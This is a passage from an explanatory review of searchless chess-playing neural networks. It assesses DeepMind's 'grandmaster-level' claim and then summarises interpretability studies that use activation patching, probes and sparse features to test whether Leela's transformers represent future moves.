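Part of the difference comes from how the players choose moves. The best move in a puzzle is often surprising, and a player that evaluates each legal move separately will still consider it. The Leela project (Lc0, 2024) estimated that one-ply value play is about 150 points stronger than policy play on puzzles. Most positions in a game are quieter, and in those a policy trained on the choices of a strong search loses little.

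Miłosz and colleagues tested the connection between puzzle solving and playing strength by training one copy of their network only on puzzles. That copy made the largest tactical gains of any version in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo points in play. Puzzle scores and ratings therefore can't substitute for each other.

Small differences in scores between papers are even less informative. The 270M network solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles when Ruoss and colleagues tested it, 94.2 percent when Monroe and colleagues did, and 93.5 percent when Monroe and Chalmers did, although all three tests used the same 10,000 puzzles.

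### Is this grandmaster level?

Ruoss and colleagues describe their largest network as playing at grandmaster level. Grandmaster is the highest title of FIDE, the international chess federation, and requires a FIDE rating of 2500. The network has never had a FIDE rating. They base their claim on 174 games against people on Lichess, in which the network reached a Lichess rating of 2895. The games were blitz, a form of chess with only a few minutes per player. In another 228 games, nearly all against bots (programs with their own Lichess accounts), it reached 2299.

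The researchers offer three explanations for the gap. People tend to resign when losing badly, while bots play on, and the network sometimes fails to finish a won game. People on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people do.

Rating drift between the human and bot groups probably explains a large part of the gap. Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position is stronger than any human, yet it reached only 2940 against the same kind of opposition, so a rating of 2299 among bots is not equivalent to a person's rating of 2299. Tactical mistakes also matter. The researchers recruited strong players to study the games, and these players found that most of the losses to bots were each explained by a single blunder.

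The rating against people may overstate the network's strength. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, an online essay, estimates that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points above FIDE ratings for players of equal skill, which would put the network between about 2600 and 2700. The essay adds that the gap may be wider for top players, since former world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak Lichess rating is 500 points above his peak FIDE rating. Subtracting 500 points would put the network at about 2400, too low for the grandmaster title.

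The opponents were also self-selected, because Lichess doesn't pair bots with people automatically and everyone who played the network had gone looking for a bot to challenge. Sadler (2024), in *The Google Searchless chess engine*, looked at the published games and thought the human opposition was not that strong, or perhaps having a bad day. Ratings become imprecise when one side wins nearly every game. By the Elo formula, a score of 98 percent corresponds to a lead of 676 points and a score of 99 percent to 798, so against weak opposition a couple of results in 174 games can move the estimate by more than 100 points.

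Members of the DeepMind team replied under the essay that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against people ranging from beginners to grandmasters. They added that some opponents rated around 1500 were much stronger players using second accounts. The essay's author accepted this and put a correction at the top. A frequent Lichess player also commented that most grandmasters have blitz ratings of 2600 to 2800 there, which would place 2895 comfortably among them. However, the team had not published the 6–0 result or the number of losses, and a 6–0 score against one grandmaster is weak evidence of how the network would do against others.

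Sadler is a grandmaster with a FIDE rating between 2600 and 2700, and had already played 101 training games against an older Leela network that chose its moves without search. He scored 78 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 220 rating points and would put the network between 2380 and 2480. His own estimate was a little higher, 2450 to 2550, but he called it unreliable. He guessed from the published games that DeepMind's network was about as strong as the older Leela network, and he expected a new match against a current Leela network to be much closer.

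These results all come from fast chess, where the network has an advantage. A person can calculate far more in two hours than in three minutes, but a searchless network plays the same move either way. Miłosz and colleagues stress that nobody has evaluated these networks at the slow time controls on which a grandmaster's reputation depends. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* still calls BT4 grandmaster-level and reports that its policy won all five games against a human rated above 2100. However, a player rated only 2300 would win all five about a quarter of the time if no games were drawn. The best searchless networks play blitz at or near grandmaster strength, but their strength in slow chess is unknown.

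### Was it new?

Another objection concerned priority. The first version of the DeepMind paper, from February 2024, did not mention that Leela already used transformers, and readers of the essay objected that Leela's newest networks might be stronger without search. Later that month the Leela project published its own comparison on difficult Lichess puzzles, *How Well Do Lc0 Networks Compare to the Greatest Transformer Network from DeepMind?*

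The Lc0 team tested its networks on 1,000 puzzles and took the scores for the 270M network from a chart in DeepMind's paper. With one-ply value play, Lc0's latest networks did significantly better than the 270M network. BT4 did better even when it chose moves with its policy, which takes a single forward pass. The two sets of puzzles probably weren't identical, and puzzles are a poor guide to playing strength, but later tournaments by Monroe and colleagues had similar results.

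Ruoss and colleagues added T82 to the final version of their paper and acknowledge that Leela's networks reach higher ratings without search. They reply that they wanted to find out how much of Stockfish's search-based judgment a standard transformer, with little adaptation to chess, could learn from labels, not to build the best engine. The objection therefore rules out any claim that theirs was the first network of this strength, but it doesn't affect their result about learning from Stockfish.

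T82's policy uses one forward pass per move and tied with the 270M network, which uses about 30. Leela-CF's policy is slightly ahead of the 270M network. So even if the 270M network's multiple passes mean it isn't truly searchless, that does little to weaken the case for searchless play in general.

### Weaknesses in play

Searchless players lose mainly through short tactical oversights. In one loss to a bot, the 270M network captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop. White pushed a pawn from g3 to g4, which blocked the bishop's retreat and opened a line from White's queen to h3. The queen took the bishop on White's next turn, a capture that a four-ply search would have found.

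In another game, the network captured a knight on b4 with a rook and evaluated the position as better for Black, while Stockfish evaluated it as better for White. One more turn of play corrected the network's evaluation, which then matched Stockfish's.

Longer combinations are harder still. The Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues started from found 77 percent of forced mates in four (seven plies), and their additional training raised this to 81 percent. This is impressive for one forward pass, but Stockfish solves nearly all such problems in a fraction of a second.

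In quiet positions, however, a network without search can judge better than an engine that searches. Monroe and Chalmers describe an endgame in which Leela, with search, held a draw against Stockfish by building a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break. Without search, their CF-240M network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 percent and put the chance of a draw at 76 percent. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated its own position as winning by the equivalent of seven pawns. Its evaluation stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves. Fortresses are difficult for a search because nothing changes within the plies it can examine, but a network can learn to recognize such positions.

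In won positions, the ChessBench networks tend to switch between plans and can fail to win as a result. In a game against a human, the 9M network could have forced mate in three with one knight check but played another that forced mate in five. The slower mate still wins if the network follows through, but it keeps no record of its previous plan and may start a different one on the next turn. Every extra turn is another chance to blunder, so some won games end in draws or even losses. Stockfish's help in completely won positions reduces this risk, but the Lichess ratings therefore measure the network with that help.

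The ChessBench networks also cannot detect repeated positions, because they receive only the current one. This matters because a game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times. The program around the network therefore checks whether each move would cause a third occurrence and, if so, replaces the network's estimate for that move with 50 percent, the value of a draw. If the network estimates 80 percent for a repeating move and 70 percent for another, the program plays the second move and keeps its winning chances. If every other move is below 50 percent, it takes the draw.

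This correction works only when a repetition is imminent. The network still can't predict one further ahead, so an opponent in a bad position may be able to force it. Leela's usual input records recent repetitions, so its networks have at least some of the information needed to predict them.

A player that always picks its top-rated move is also predictable, so someone who beats it once could, in principle, win again by repeating the same game. To make this harder on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues had their program add a little randomness to its first five moves of each game. They still could not rule out that a persistent opponent would find and exploit a weakness.

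## What evidence shows that a chess network represents future moves?

Playing strength alone can't show how a searchless network picks its moves, so Jenner and colleagues examined the internal computations of one. They ran T82, a Leela transformer, without search. It has 15 layers, one token for each of the 64 squares, and 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2 language model.

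T82's policy head scores a move from its source and target squares, which led to the hypothesis that earlier layers also store information about a future move on the squares it involves.

In one example from the paper, White sacrifices a knight on g6 with check. When Black's h7 pawn captures it, the h-file opens and White's rook can mate by moving from d4 to h4. If the network represents this future rook move, the activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the knight doesn't land on h4.

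### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues don't claim that T82 looks ahead in every position. They wanted positions where a simple heuristic would probably fail, and began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose principal variations are at least three plies long. To remove the easy ones they used Little Demon 2, a convolutional Leela network with only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the dataset if it met three conditions:

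- Little Demon 2 gives none of the solver's moves a probability above 10 percent.
- T82 gives every one of the solver's moves at least 50 percent.
- Little Demon 2 gives the opponent's reply at ply 2 at least 50 percent.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5 percent of the original set. Most of the others were excluded because the weak network could solve them. Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same criteria and got 23,601 puzzles.

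The requirement that T82 solve the puzzle is for convenience. When the network fails, it may still represent a future line, but the researchers wouldn't know which of the many wrong lines to look for. The condition on the opponent's reply has a similar purpose. If Black had two good answers to the knight check, White's next move would depend on Black's choice, so there would be no single move at ply 3 to test for.

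Jenner and colleagues report that they set the thresholds for these filters by looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on any results from the network's internals. Adjusting the filters until the experiments worked could have biased the results.

### Swapping activations between two positions

Their main tool is activation patching, which measures how much the network's output depends on one piece of its internal state. For each puzzle it works as follows:

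1. Run the network on the original position and record the probability of the right move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position and save all the activations.
3. Run it on the original position again, but at one layer replace the 768 numbers on one square with those from the altered position.
4. Let the remaining layers run normally and measure how far the log odds of the right move fall.

A large fall means that the chosen square, at that layer, held information that the network needed and that differs between the two positions. With 64 squares and 15 layers, each puzzle has 960 places to test.

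The result depends heavily on how the position is altered. If the two positions differed in many ways, activations would differ everywhere and the test would provide little evidence about look-ahead. If the change made the right move bad for an obvious reason, such as an enemy pawn attacking the square where the piece lands, the test would mostly detect simple heuristics. Jenner and colleagues therefore wanted small changes that matter only because of later moves.

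A program therefore generated a few hundred legal variants of each position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. It kept a variant only if T82's probability for the original best move fell below 10 percent while Little Demon 2's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2. It also rejected variants that were much better for the player to move, since these usually just added a more attractive move, such as capturing a free queen. Of the remaining variants, it chose the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

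In the example, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and the black king in the corner. A pawn there blocks the rook's check, so White has given up a knight for nothing. Little Demon 2 already assigned the sacrifice a low probability, so its output barely changes.

### The square where the rook will land

In the example, patching has the largest effect at square h6 in an early layer, at h4 in the middle layers, and at g6 in the late layers.

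The effects of h6 and g6 follow from the setup. The two inputs differ only on h6, so every later difference must start there, and the policy head uses the activations on g6 to score the knight move. Neither the architecture nor the alteration gives h4 a similar role, and its effect stands out because the rook will land there at ply 3.

The same pattern holds on average across the dataset. At layer 10, patching the target square of ply 3 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88, with a margin of error of 0.04. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares left after excluding that square, the altered square and the target square of ply 1. Those maxima averaged only 0.55. The comparison is demanding because it uses whichever of the 61 squares had the largest effect in each puzzle.

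To turn a fall in log odds into probabilities, start from the definition

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50 percent has log odds of ln(1), or 0. After a fall of 1.88 the log odds are −1.88, and solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) = 1 / (1 + 6.55) ≈ 0.13

So a move with a probability of 50 percent drops to 13 percent. The same fall changes the probability by a different amount when the move starts with a higher probability. The middle row of the table uses 70.7 percent, the probability that Sandmann and colleagues report for the knight move in T82's final output.

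| Probability before | After a fall of 0.55 | After a fall of 1.5 | After a fall of 1.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 18% | 13% |
| 70.7% | 58% | 35% | 27% |
| 90% | 84% | 67% | 58% |

In the bottom row, the right move remains the network's top choice even after a fall of 1.88. The experiments therefore measure lost confidence, and a large effect doesn't always change the network's move.

Sandmann and colleagues also used a logit lens on this puzzle, passing the activations after each of the network's 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, through the policy head. After layer 0, a queen check on g8 has the highest probability, at 40 percent. In the middle layers, the top move is a rook move to c4 that attacks Black's queen, which leads through layer 8. The knight sacrifice takes the lead at layer 9 with 14.7 percent and rises to 53.1 percent at layer 12. In this puzzle at least, the sacrifice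 becomes the top move at about the depth where the target square of ply 3 matters most.

The patching result alone shows where the network stores information it depends on, but not what that information is. The activations on h4 might represent "the rook will give mate from here", or they might represent "the h-file is open", which a network could use as one condition in a memorized pattern. The main dispute about these experiments is whether the second possibility counts as look-ahead.

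Jenner and colleagues don't know why the squares of the opponent's reply at ply 2 don't have a comparable effect. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much representation, or that hiding Black's best reply from the network doesn't make White's first move look any worse. They also don't know why target squares matter so much more than source squares, both for ply 3 and for the move the network is about to play.

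Repeating the experiments with the value head's estimate of the chance of winning, instead of the policy head's probability for the right move, produced similar effects. The agreement is reassuring but adds little independent evidence, because the two heads share almost all of the network.

### A link from h4 to g6

If the important information is on h4 in the middle layers and the policy head scores the knight move from g6, one or more attention heads must move that information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other.

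One of L12H12's 4,096 attention weights moves information from the target square of ply 3 to the target square of ply 1 (from h4 to g6 in the example). This weight is the largest in 29.8 percent of puzzles, compared with about 0.02 percent if the largest weight fell on a random pair of squares.

A large weight doesn't prove that the output depends on it, so the researchers performed an ablation in which they set only that weight to zero. In more than 10 percent of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The ablated weight is one of about 1.5 million attention weights that the network computes in a forward pass.

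The depth of L12H12 also fits the patching results. The target square of ply 3 matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the target square of ply 1 matters most after layer 12. Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", meaning from a later move on the board to an earlier one, within a single forward pass.

This is the most specific of their results, since it identifies a route between two squares and shows that the output depends on it. But the effect is uneven, and in most puzzles removing the weight lowers the log odds by less than 1.5, so L12H12 can't be the whole mechanism. Other heads may carry the same information, and Sandmann and colleagues tested further look-ahead heads that Cruz had identified.

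*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* used a different method and found a similar route in BT4, the larger Leela network. The method breaks each layer's activity into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any given moment, and measures how the probability of a move changes when one feature is removed. For the same knight sacrifice, the paper reports a group of features on h4 that represent an attack by a rook. A feature in layer 14 passes this information to g6, where the network also represents that Black's h7 pawn defends the square. The match is encouraging because the analysis didn't target attention heads chosen in advance. However, it is a case study of one position, and people had to interpret what the features mean.

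### What the rook would do on h4

Representing a future move is only useful if the network can also work out what the move achieves. A rook on h4 matters because of the squares it would attack from there. Jenner and colleagues looked for this calculation in attention heads they call piece-movement heads, whose attention patterns resemble the legal moves of one kind of piece. They identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads by inspecting the patterns in random positions. These heads are spread fairly evenly through the layers.

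The analysis leaves out kings, pawns and queens for practical reasons. Few puzzles in the dataset start with a king move. Pawns move and capture differently, and different attention heads seem to handle the two. The network has at most a handful of queen heads, perhaps because it combines rook and bishop heads to handle queens.

The ablation blocks information leaving the target square of ply 3, but only in the heads that match the piece moving there. In the example, the square is h4 and the heads are the rook heads. The ablation keeps the link from h4 back to the rook's current square, d4, so that the network can still represent the rook's move but loses access to its consequences. For a rook move, it sets 63 weights to zero in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in total, which makes it far larger than the intervention on L12H12.

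Jenner and colleagues ran this test only on puzzles with principal variations longer than three plies, which leave more play to analyze after ply 3. In 60 percent of these puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. The knight sacrifice illustrates the method, but it isn't counted in this result because it ends in mate at ply 3.

An ablation of this size might hurt the network simply by disrupting it, so the researchers ran two controls. One cut the information leaving the same square in the heads for other kinds of piece, and the other cut the information leaving a random square. Both had little effect. The damage therefore depends on the combination of the right square and the right kind of piece, as one would expect if the network were working out what a rook could do from h4.

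The result gives less evidence about when the network uses this information. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that the same heads probably also serve simpler purposes, such as tracking which pieces currently attack each other. Blocking them could therefore remove facts about the current position that involve the square. The controls make this less likely to explain the whole effect, but they don't rule it out.

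### Reading the future move from the activations

The experiments so far damage the network and measure how much its performance drops. Another method trains a small model, called a probe, to predict a fact from the unaltered network's activations, in this case the target square of ply 3.

L12H12 inspired the design of the probe. An attention head compares two squares by multiplying their activations by learned matrices and taking the dot product of the results. The probe does the same with matrices of its own:

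Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

Here t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of plies 1 and 3, y is a candidate for t₃, and h_y is the 768 activations on square y after a given layer. The matrices U and V each reduce 768 numbers to 32. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The constant c is the same for every candidate, so as written it doesn't affect the probabilities.

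In the example, t₁ is g6, which can be read from the network's own output. The probe multiplies the activations on g6 by V and those on each candidate square by U, then takes the dot product for each pair. If h4 gets the highest score, the prediction is correct. A second probe of the same form starts from h4 and predicts the square the piece comes from, which should be d4.

Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92 percent after layer 12. This is the accuracy for predicting the target square, though the paper's abstract gives it as the accuracy for predicting the move. Sandmann and colleagues reached 90 percent on their own set of solved puzzles.

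A probe can sometimes learn to solve a problem itself instead of finding an answer the network has already computed. To check for this, the researchers trained the same probe on a copy of T82 with random parameters, where its accuracy was only 15 percent. Random guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2 percent of the time, so the probe can learn a little on its own, but far too little to explain its 92 percent accuracy on the trained network.

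However, the random network is a fairly weak comparison. Training gives T82 many useful features, such as which squares a rook can reach and which of those squares are in line with the enemy king. A probe could combine these features to predict h4 even if the network itself never combines them. A stronger baseline would be a trained network that has good chess features but doesn't look ahead, but nobody knows how to get one.

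In the interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that the probe would be "very suggestive" but hard to interpret if it were the only result. The probe is plainly about future moves, but it shows only a correlation. The interventions complement this by showing that the output depends on particular activations, though it takes an argument to connect those activations with future moves.

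A more direct test would use the probe to edit the network's activations. If the probe has found the network's representation of the rook's move, changing that representation should make the network plan a different move. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the direction found by the probe often hurts performance, but so do other changes of similar size. The team had no result in which adding such a direction made the network choose a different move.

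### How the selection of puzzles limits the results

Sacrifices are more common in the dataset than in the original Lichess puzzles, probably because Little Demon 2 is bad at finding them. In 83 percent of the dataset's puzzles, plies 1 and 2 have the same target square, usually because the solver gives up a piece and the opponent takes it. The share is 47 percent in the original puzzles. In the example, the knight and the pawn both land on g6.

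The effects are generally much stronger when the two squares coincide. Jenner and colleagues separately analyzed the roughly 3,800 puzzles (17 percent) where the squares differ. Most of the patterns persisted in weaker form, but the result for L12H12 reversed. The head mattered less overall, and removing its other 4,095 weights did more damage than removing the one that links plies 3 and 1.

In most puzzles, plies 1 and 2 have the same target square. The researchers used puzzles where the squares differ to test whether L12H12 sends its information to the ply 2 square instead, and found an even smaller effect than for ply 1. They suggest that the head may do something else in these positions. The claim that L12H12 carries information back from a future move is therefore well supported for sacrifices but doubtful for other tactics.

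Choosing forced lines also makes the probe's task easier, because Black has only one sensible reply and White only one winning continuation. The probe's 92 percent accuracy may not carry over to ordinary middlegames, where the network's move at ply 3 depends on the opponent's reply.

Solved puzzles can't show what happens when the network fails, although Sandmann and colleagues later found similar patterns in puzzles it gets wrong. The effects are also inconsistent within the selected set, and Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show essentially none. The team looked at a number of these and could usually find a reason, but Jenner conceded that these after-the-fact explanations might not convince readers. Jenner guessed that the network always does some look-ahead but that heuristics often settle the choice without it. The experiments don't test that guess, because they cover only positions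 selected for their difficulty.

Jenner told Filan that the experiments also don't distinguish between two algorithms the network might be using. It might start from an attractive possibility, such as a rook mate on h4, and look for a move that prepares it. Or it might start from candidate moves, such as the knight check, and evaluate what could follow each one. Either algorithm would put important information on h4 and carry it to g6.

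## How far ahead does the network look, and does it compare alternatives?

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play to ply 3. Cruz extended their experiments on the same network, T82, to plies 5 and 7, and then to positions with two competing lines. Cruz calls plies "moves", so the claim that the network processes positions "up to seven moves ahead" refers to ply 7, the player's fourth turn.

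### Sorting puzzles by their squares

Jenner and colleagues found that their results depended on whether plies 1 and 2 land on the same square. Longer lines have many more ways for plies to share a target square, so Cruz labeled each puzzle by its pattern of target squares. The first target square is labeled 1, and a new digit appears only when a piece lands on a square where no earlier ply landed.

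The knight sacrifice from the previous section, with target squares g6, g6 and h4, has the pattern 112. If Black had replied on some third square, the pattern would be 123. Cruz adds the prefix M when the line ends in mate and N when it doesn't, so the sacrifice belongs to M112.

Cruz used three datasets: about 22,000 puzzles from Jenner and colleagues for lines of three and five plies, 2,200 puzzles for lines of seven plies, and 609 puzzles with two competing lines. Cruz loosened the filters for seven-ply puzzles because they are scarce. The weak comparison network could give the right first move a probability of up to 20 percent, and Black's first reply no longer had to be obvious. T82 still had to give each of the first three plies a probability of at least 50 percent, but it didn't have to find plies 5 and 7.

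### Plies 5 and 7

In most five-ply patterns, patching the target square of ply 5 lowered the log odds of the right first move. The size of the effect depended on how the last three plies related to each other.

| Last three plies | Examples | Effect of patching the last target square |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent captures the piece that just moved, player then lands elsewhere | 112, 11223, 1123445 | Strong at plies 3 and 5, small at ply 7 |
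| All three land on different squares | 123, 11234, 1123456 | Moderate at plies 3 and 5, small at ply 7 |
| Player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | 122, 11233, 1123455 | Weakest at every distance |

The order is the same at plies 3 and 5, which suggests that the network uses similar mechanisms for both. At ply 7 the first two rows are about equal. Cruz found this ordering in the same results that support it, and attention heads don't follow it in every pattern, so it needs to be tested on new puzzles.

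Probe accuracy also fell steadily with distance for the pattern 1123456. Jenner and colleagues had reached 92 percent accuracy for ply 3 on their own dataset, but Cruz's probe for ply 7 did only slightly better than the same probe on a network with random parameters. From this and the small patching effect, Cruz concluded that ply 7 is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

Some of that limit may come from the test. A seven-ply line contains three replies by the opponent, and if the network predicts a different reply at any point, its seventh ply won't match the puzzle's. Suppose the network's line always matches the puzzle's for the first three plies, then has an 80 percent chance of matching at each later ply. The two lines would match through ply 7 in only 41 percent of cases (0.8⁴), even if the network always represented a seven-ply line. The looser filters also let in puzzles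 that a heuristic might solve.

Solving long puzzles doesn't establish how far ahead the network looks either. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin and colleagues report that BT4, the larger Leela network, solves 77.6 percent of mates in four (seven plies) and 70.7 percent of mates in five (nine plies) without search. But the network could choose the first moves because the attack looks promising, without calculating the mate, and it runs a new forward pass at every turn, when the mate is closer.

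### What happens to the opponent's replies

The evidence on whether the network takes the opponent's replies into account is mixed. Patching a separate target square for ply 2 or 4 did not have a significant direct effect in any pattern. Yet in 12345 puzzles, where all the squares differ, a probe predicted both the opponent's and the player's squares with high accuracy, generally peaking at layer 13. Ply 4 was harder to predict than ply 5, even though it comes sooner.

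A probe can find information that the output no longer depends on. If the network has already used Black's pawn capture on g6 to work out that the h-file will be open, and has stored that fact on h4, then patching g6 or h7 in a later layer doesn't remove the stored fact. Cruz similarly suggests that the network uses replies indirectly.

The other possibility is that the network makes little use of the reply, and the probe predicts it from general facts such as which captures are available. The baseline somewhat supports this for ply 2, because the probe on the random network was notably more accurate for plies 1 and 2 than for later ones.

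### Different heads for different patterns

L12H12, the attention head that links the target square of ply 3 to that of ply 1, is not a general look-ahead component. Patching its output lowered the log odds by 0.73 in three-ply puzzles with pattern 112, the largest effect of any head in any three-ply pattern. In patterns 122 and 123, no single head had a large effect. In pattern 111, where all three plies land on one square, two heads in layer 11 had the largest effects, but cutting individual links within them did little, so their role is unclear.

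In longer lines, L12H12 also has links that skip plies. In the pattern 11223, it carries information from the target square of ply 5 to the target square of ply 3, and also directly to the target square of ply 1. Cruz found a small link from ply 7 to ply 1 in a few seven-ply patterns. Another head, L12H17, matters only in the longer lines. The network relies on it more than on L12H12 when the last move returns to the first square, as in 11231.

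L12H12 also does more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 does more in lines that don't. T82 seems to have several partly specialized routes, although at least one of them works at more than one distance. A textbook search would run the same procedure for both kinds of line, and only the final value would differ.

### Two competing lines

To find out whether the network represents more than one line, Cruz looked for puzzles where it hesitates between two first moves. The conditions were strict:

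- T82 gives each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent.
- After either one, it gives a single reply at least 70 percent, and then a single follow-up at least 70 percent.
- One of the two lines is the puzzle's principal variation, which is three plies long and doesn't end in mate.
- The player's two moves in each line land on four different squares in all.

Only 609 of about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles qualified. T82 rates the two lines as equally good, but a Lichess puzzle has one winning move, so T82 normally overrates the other line.

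With the two lines labeled A and B, patching the target square of B's first move consistently raised the log odds of A's first move, and vice versa. Patching the target square of B's later move, at ply 3, also often raised the log odds of A's first move. Cruz charts this second effect for four patterns with 36 to 111 puzzles each, and the effects are smaller than in the single-line experiments.

Cruz concludes that the network considers several sequences of moves. This seems right, because the later move of each line affects the output in the same forward pass. It is harder to tell whether the network compares the lines. Move probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so lowering the probability of one move would raise that of another even if the network never compared them.

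For example, suppose A and B each have a probability of 45 percent and all other moves share 10 percent. Patching B's later square lowers B's raw score by 1, which multiplies its weight by e⁻¹, or 0.37, and changes nothing else:

new probability of A = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45 × 0.37 + 0.10) ≈ 0.63

A's log odds rise from −0.20 to 0.53, although the network's assessment of A is unchanged. Cruz's results could therefore come from two separate evaluations that affect each other only in the final conversion of scores into probabilities. Measuring the raw scores would help, because if patching B's later square also changed A's raw score relative to the unrelated moves, the lines would be interacting inside the network.

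Scoring each line and taking the highest score, much as a simple search does at its first ply, could count as comparing alternatives, but only if the scores reflect where the lines lead. The experiment shows that B's score depends on B's later move, but not that the network has rated the position after that move.

Jenner told Filan about an informal test that avoids the problem with probabilities by using the network's evaluation of the position, which isn't divided among moves. The team set up a few puzzles in which either of two first moves starts a mating sequence. The evaluation stayed high when they disrupted just one of the moves, but disrupting both lowered it by more than the two separate effects would predict, as if the network took the maximum of the two lines. This is closer to what a search computes, but the team tried the test only briefly and never published it.

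L12H12 shows little sign of interaction between lines. In the two-line puzzles, it connected ply 3 to ply 1 within each line but made no significant connection between lines. Cruz did find such connections in hand-built positions with two different mates in two, but in the simplest of these the network played neither mate. Cruz built the positions because the Lichess database seemed to contain none, and wondered whether any had appeared in T82's training. The simpler explanation for their absence from the database is that a puzzle with two winning first moves wouldn't qualify.

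### Tracing the considerations behind each move

Lin and colleagues instead traced what contributes to each candidate move in BT4. This network has 15 layers like T82 but is wider, with 1,024 numbers per square and 32 attention heads per layer. A single number in its activations usually has no clear meaning because the network mixes many facts, so they trained sparse replacements for both parts of every layer.

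For the feed-forward part, which processes each square separately, the replacement is called a transcoder. It takes the same input x and tries to reproduce the same output in two steps:

z = Top-K(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

The first step computes 16,384 feature activations for a square and keeps the 30 largest. The second step adds up the output directions of those 30 features, each weighted by its activation. Because so few features are active, each tends to represent something a person can name, such as "an enemy knight is here".

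Lorsa, short for low-rank sparse attention, replaces attention. It also has 16,384 features per layer, with 30 active on each square. Each feature gathers a single number from other squares, which makes it possible to see where the information came from. For example, one feature marks the squares a bishop can reach and draws on the bishop's square.

Three chess players rated how consistently the features responded to one kind of situation. On a scale from 1 to 5, transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's ordinary neurons. The replacements account for more than 60 percent, but not all, of the variance in each part's output, and the attention replacements do worst in the middle layers, so some of the computation that matters for look-ahead may be missing.

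To connect features with moves, the researchers used steering. They ran the original network and added a feature's contribution to the residual stream, multiplied by a factor α:

new activations = old activations + α × (feature activation × feature direction)

With α = −1 this removes the feature's contribution. A pathway for a move then takes shape as follows:

1. Remove each active feature in turn and record how the probability of the move changes.
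2. Keep the features with the largest influence (the top 200 in the case studies).
3. Remove each of these again and record how much the activations of later features change.
4. Draw a link wherever a later feature changes by more than 10 percent.

One of the resulting pathways suggests that several continuations can count toward a single move. In a complex middlegame, BT4 gave a probability of 42.7 percent to a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that keeps White's advantage. The features behind it include opening a file for White's rook, moving the queen to f7 later, developing a bishop to g2, and a possible queen reply by Black. However, a pathway doesn't show whether the network worked out what follows each reply.

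### How separate are the pathways?

Lin and colleagues then compared the pathways of the network's top two moves in many positions. *Overlap* is the number of features that appear in both pathways divided by the number that appear in either. They kept 100 features per move, so 13 shared features out of 187 distinct ones give an overlap of about 7 percent.

| Positions | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 100 (approximate) |
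|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Top move leads by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% | 3 |
| Top move leads by at most 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

The other two measures use steering. *Cohesion* is the average relative change in later features of a pathway after removing an earlier feature of the same pathway. *Coupling* is the average change when the two features come from different pathways. Cohesion was higher than coupling in every group. In the group where the top move led clearly, cohesion was 67.1 percent and coupling was 1.8 percent.

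The network's design accounts for at least part of what the researchers call parallel reasoning. By BT4's last layer, nearly all of the influence on a move comes from its source and target squares, because the policy head reads only those. Moves between different squares would therefore have separate features near the last layer even if the network used only heuristics. Moves that share a source square overlap more, which fits this explanation.

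The clearest-looking figures come from positions where one move is far ahead, which are the least relevant to a choice between lines. If the top move leads by 80 percentage points, the second can have a probability of at most 10 percent, so the network has nearly rejected it. Positions with two close candidates are more informative, and the overlap in them is still only 8.39 percent. Like the behavior of L12H12 in Cruz's two-line puzzles, this suggests that the network mostly evaluates candidates in parallel, with little exchange between them before the output.

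### Parallel evaluation and tree search

A fixed-depth network could evaluate several lines at once in roughly this way. Early layers record which squares each piece attacks. Middle layers represent promising follow-ups to several first moves, on the squares where those follow-ups would land. Late layers carry the results to the squares of the first moves, and the policy head scores all the moves at once. The experiments are consistent with this account, but nobody has traced the whole process.

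A tree search examines lines in sequence and uses what it finds in one to choose where to look next. In the earlier example of the rook that must guard the back row, the search found the mating reply to the capture, then moved on to the pawn advance. If the advance had also been bad, the search could have gone back to examine the knight retreat more closely.

A forward pass has no such opportunity. If information about the mating reply reaches the capture's target square in the thirteenth of T82's 15 layers, only two layers remain. They can lower the capture's score, but they can't start analyzing the pawn advance, so the network must have done any analysis of that move in earlier layers, alongside its analysis of the capture.

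Minimax alternates between the two sides' best moves, whereas L12H12's link from ply 5 to ply 1 skips the replies in between. Neither Cruz nor Lin and colleagues report a mechanism that alternates this way.

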